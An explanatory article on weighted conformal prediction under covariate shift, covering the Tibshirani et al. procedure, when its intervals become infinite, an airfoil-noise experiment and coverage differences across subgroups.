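Conformal prediction turns a model's single prediction into a set that contains the true label with a chosen probability. For a numerical label, the set is usually an interval. The ordinary method measures the model's errors on calibration examples that were not used for training, and makes the interval wide enough to cover, say, 90% of those errors. It assumes nothing about the model, but it assumes that the new example comes from the same distribution as the calibration examples.

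Tibshirani, Foygel Barber and colleagues (2019) extended the method in *Conformal Prediction Under Covariate Shift*. To predict the label of a new target input x with probability 1 − α, the procedure is as follows:

1. Compute the error vᵢ = |yᵢ − h(xᵢ)| for each of n source calibration examples.
2. Give each error a probability of w(xᵢ)/(Σⱼ w(xⱼ) + w(x)).
3. Give the remaining probability, w(x)/(Σⱼ w(xⱼ) + w(x)), to an infinite error.
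4. Find the smallest value v such that errors of at most v have a total probability of at least 1 − α. The interval is h(x) ± v.

The probabilities come from supposing that we see all n + 1 examples without knowing which one came from the target. Under covariate shift, the probability that a given example is the target one is proportional to its weight. The new example's label is unknown, so the method can't compute its error and treats the error as infinite to be safe.

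If the new input has more than a share α of the total weight, the finite errors have a total probability below 1 − α, so the interval is infinite. With α = 10%, this happens when w(x) is more than a ninth of the sum of the calibration weights. The table shows how often it would happen when the mean of one normally distributed input shifts, assuming that 1,000 calibration weights add up to their expected value of 1,000.

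| Mean shift (standard deviations) | Target inputs with an infinite interval |
|---|---|
| 1 | Under 0.01% |
| 2 | 9% |
| 3 | 47% |
| 4 | 79% |

For the larger shifts, the weights in a typical sample add up to much less than 1,000, so the true shares are higher. An infinite interval is correct for these inputs because the calibration data contain too few comparable examples to limit the error. Clipping w(x) would make the interval finite but remove the guarantee.

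Tibshirani and colleagues tested the method on 1,503 measurements of the noise from aircraft wing sections, with an artificial shift in the inputs. Ordinary 90% intervals contained the true value only about 82% of the time. Weighting raised this to about 90%, and weights estimated with a classifier also worked well.

The guarantee requires accurate weights and covariate shift, and it holds on average over target inputs. For example, intervals that cover 90% of the whole target could cover 98% of young people and 82% of old people. In classification, the counterpart of an infinite interval is a set containing every possible label, which is equivalent to abstaining.

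In the age-group example, a few target-like examples are enough to make the intervals finite. Suppose old people are rare in the source, and k of them appear in the calibration sample in proportion to their frequency. An old person in the test data then gets 1/(2k + 1) of the total weight. With four old people in the calibration sample, this is 11% and a 90% interval is infinite. With five, it is 9% and the interval is finite, although its width depends on the largest of the five errors.
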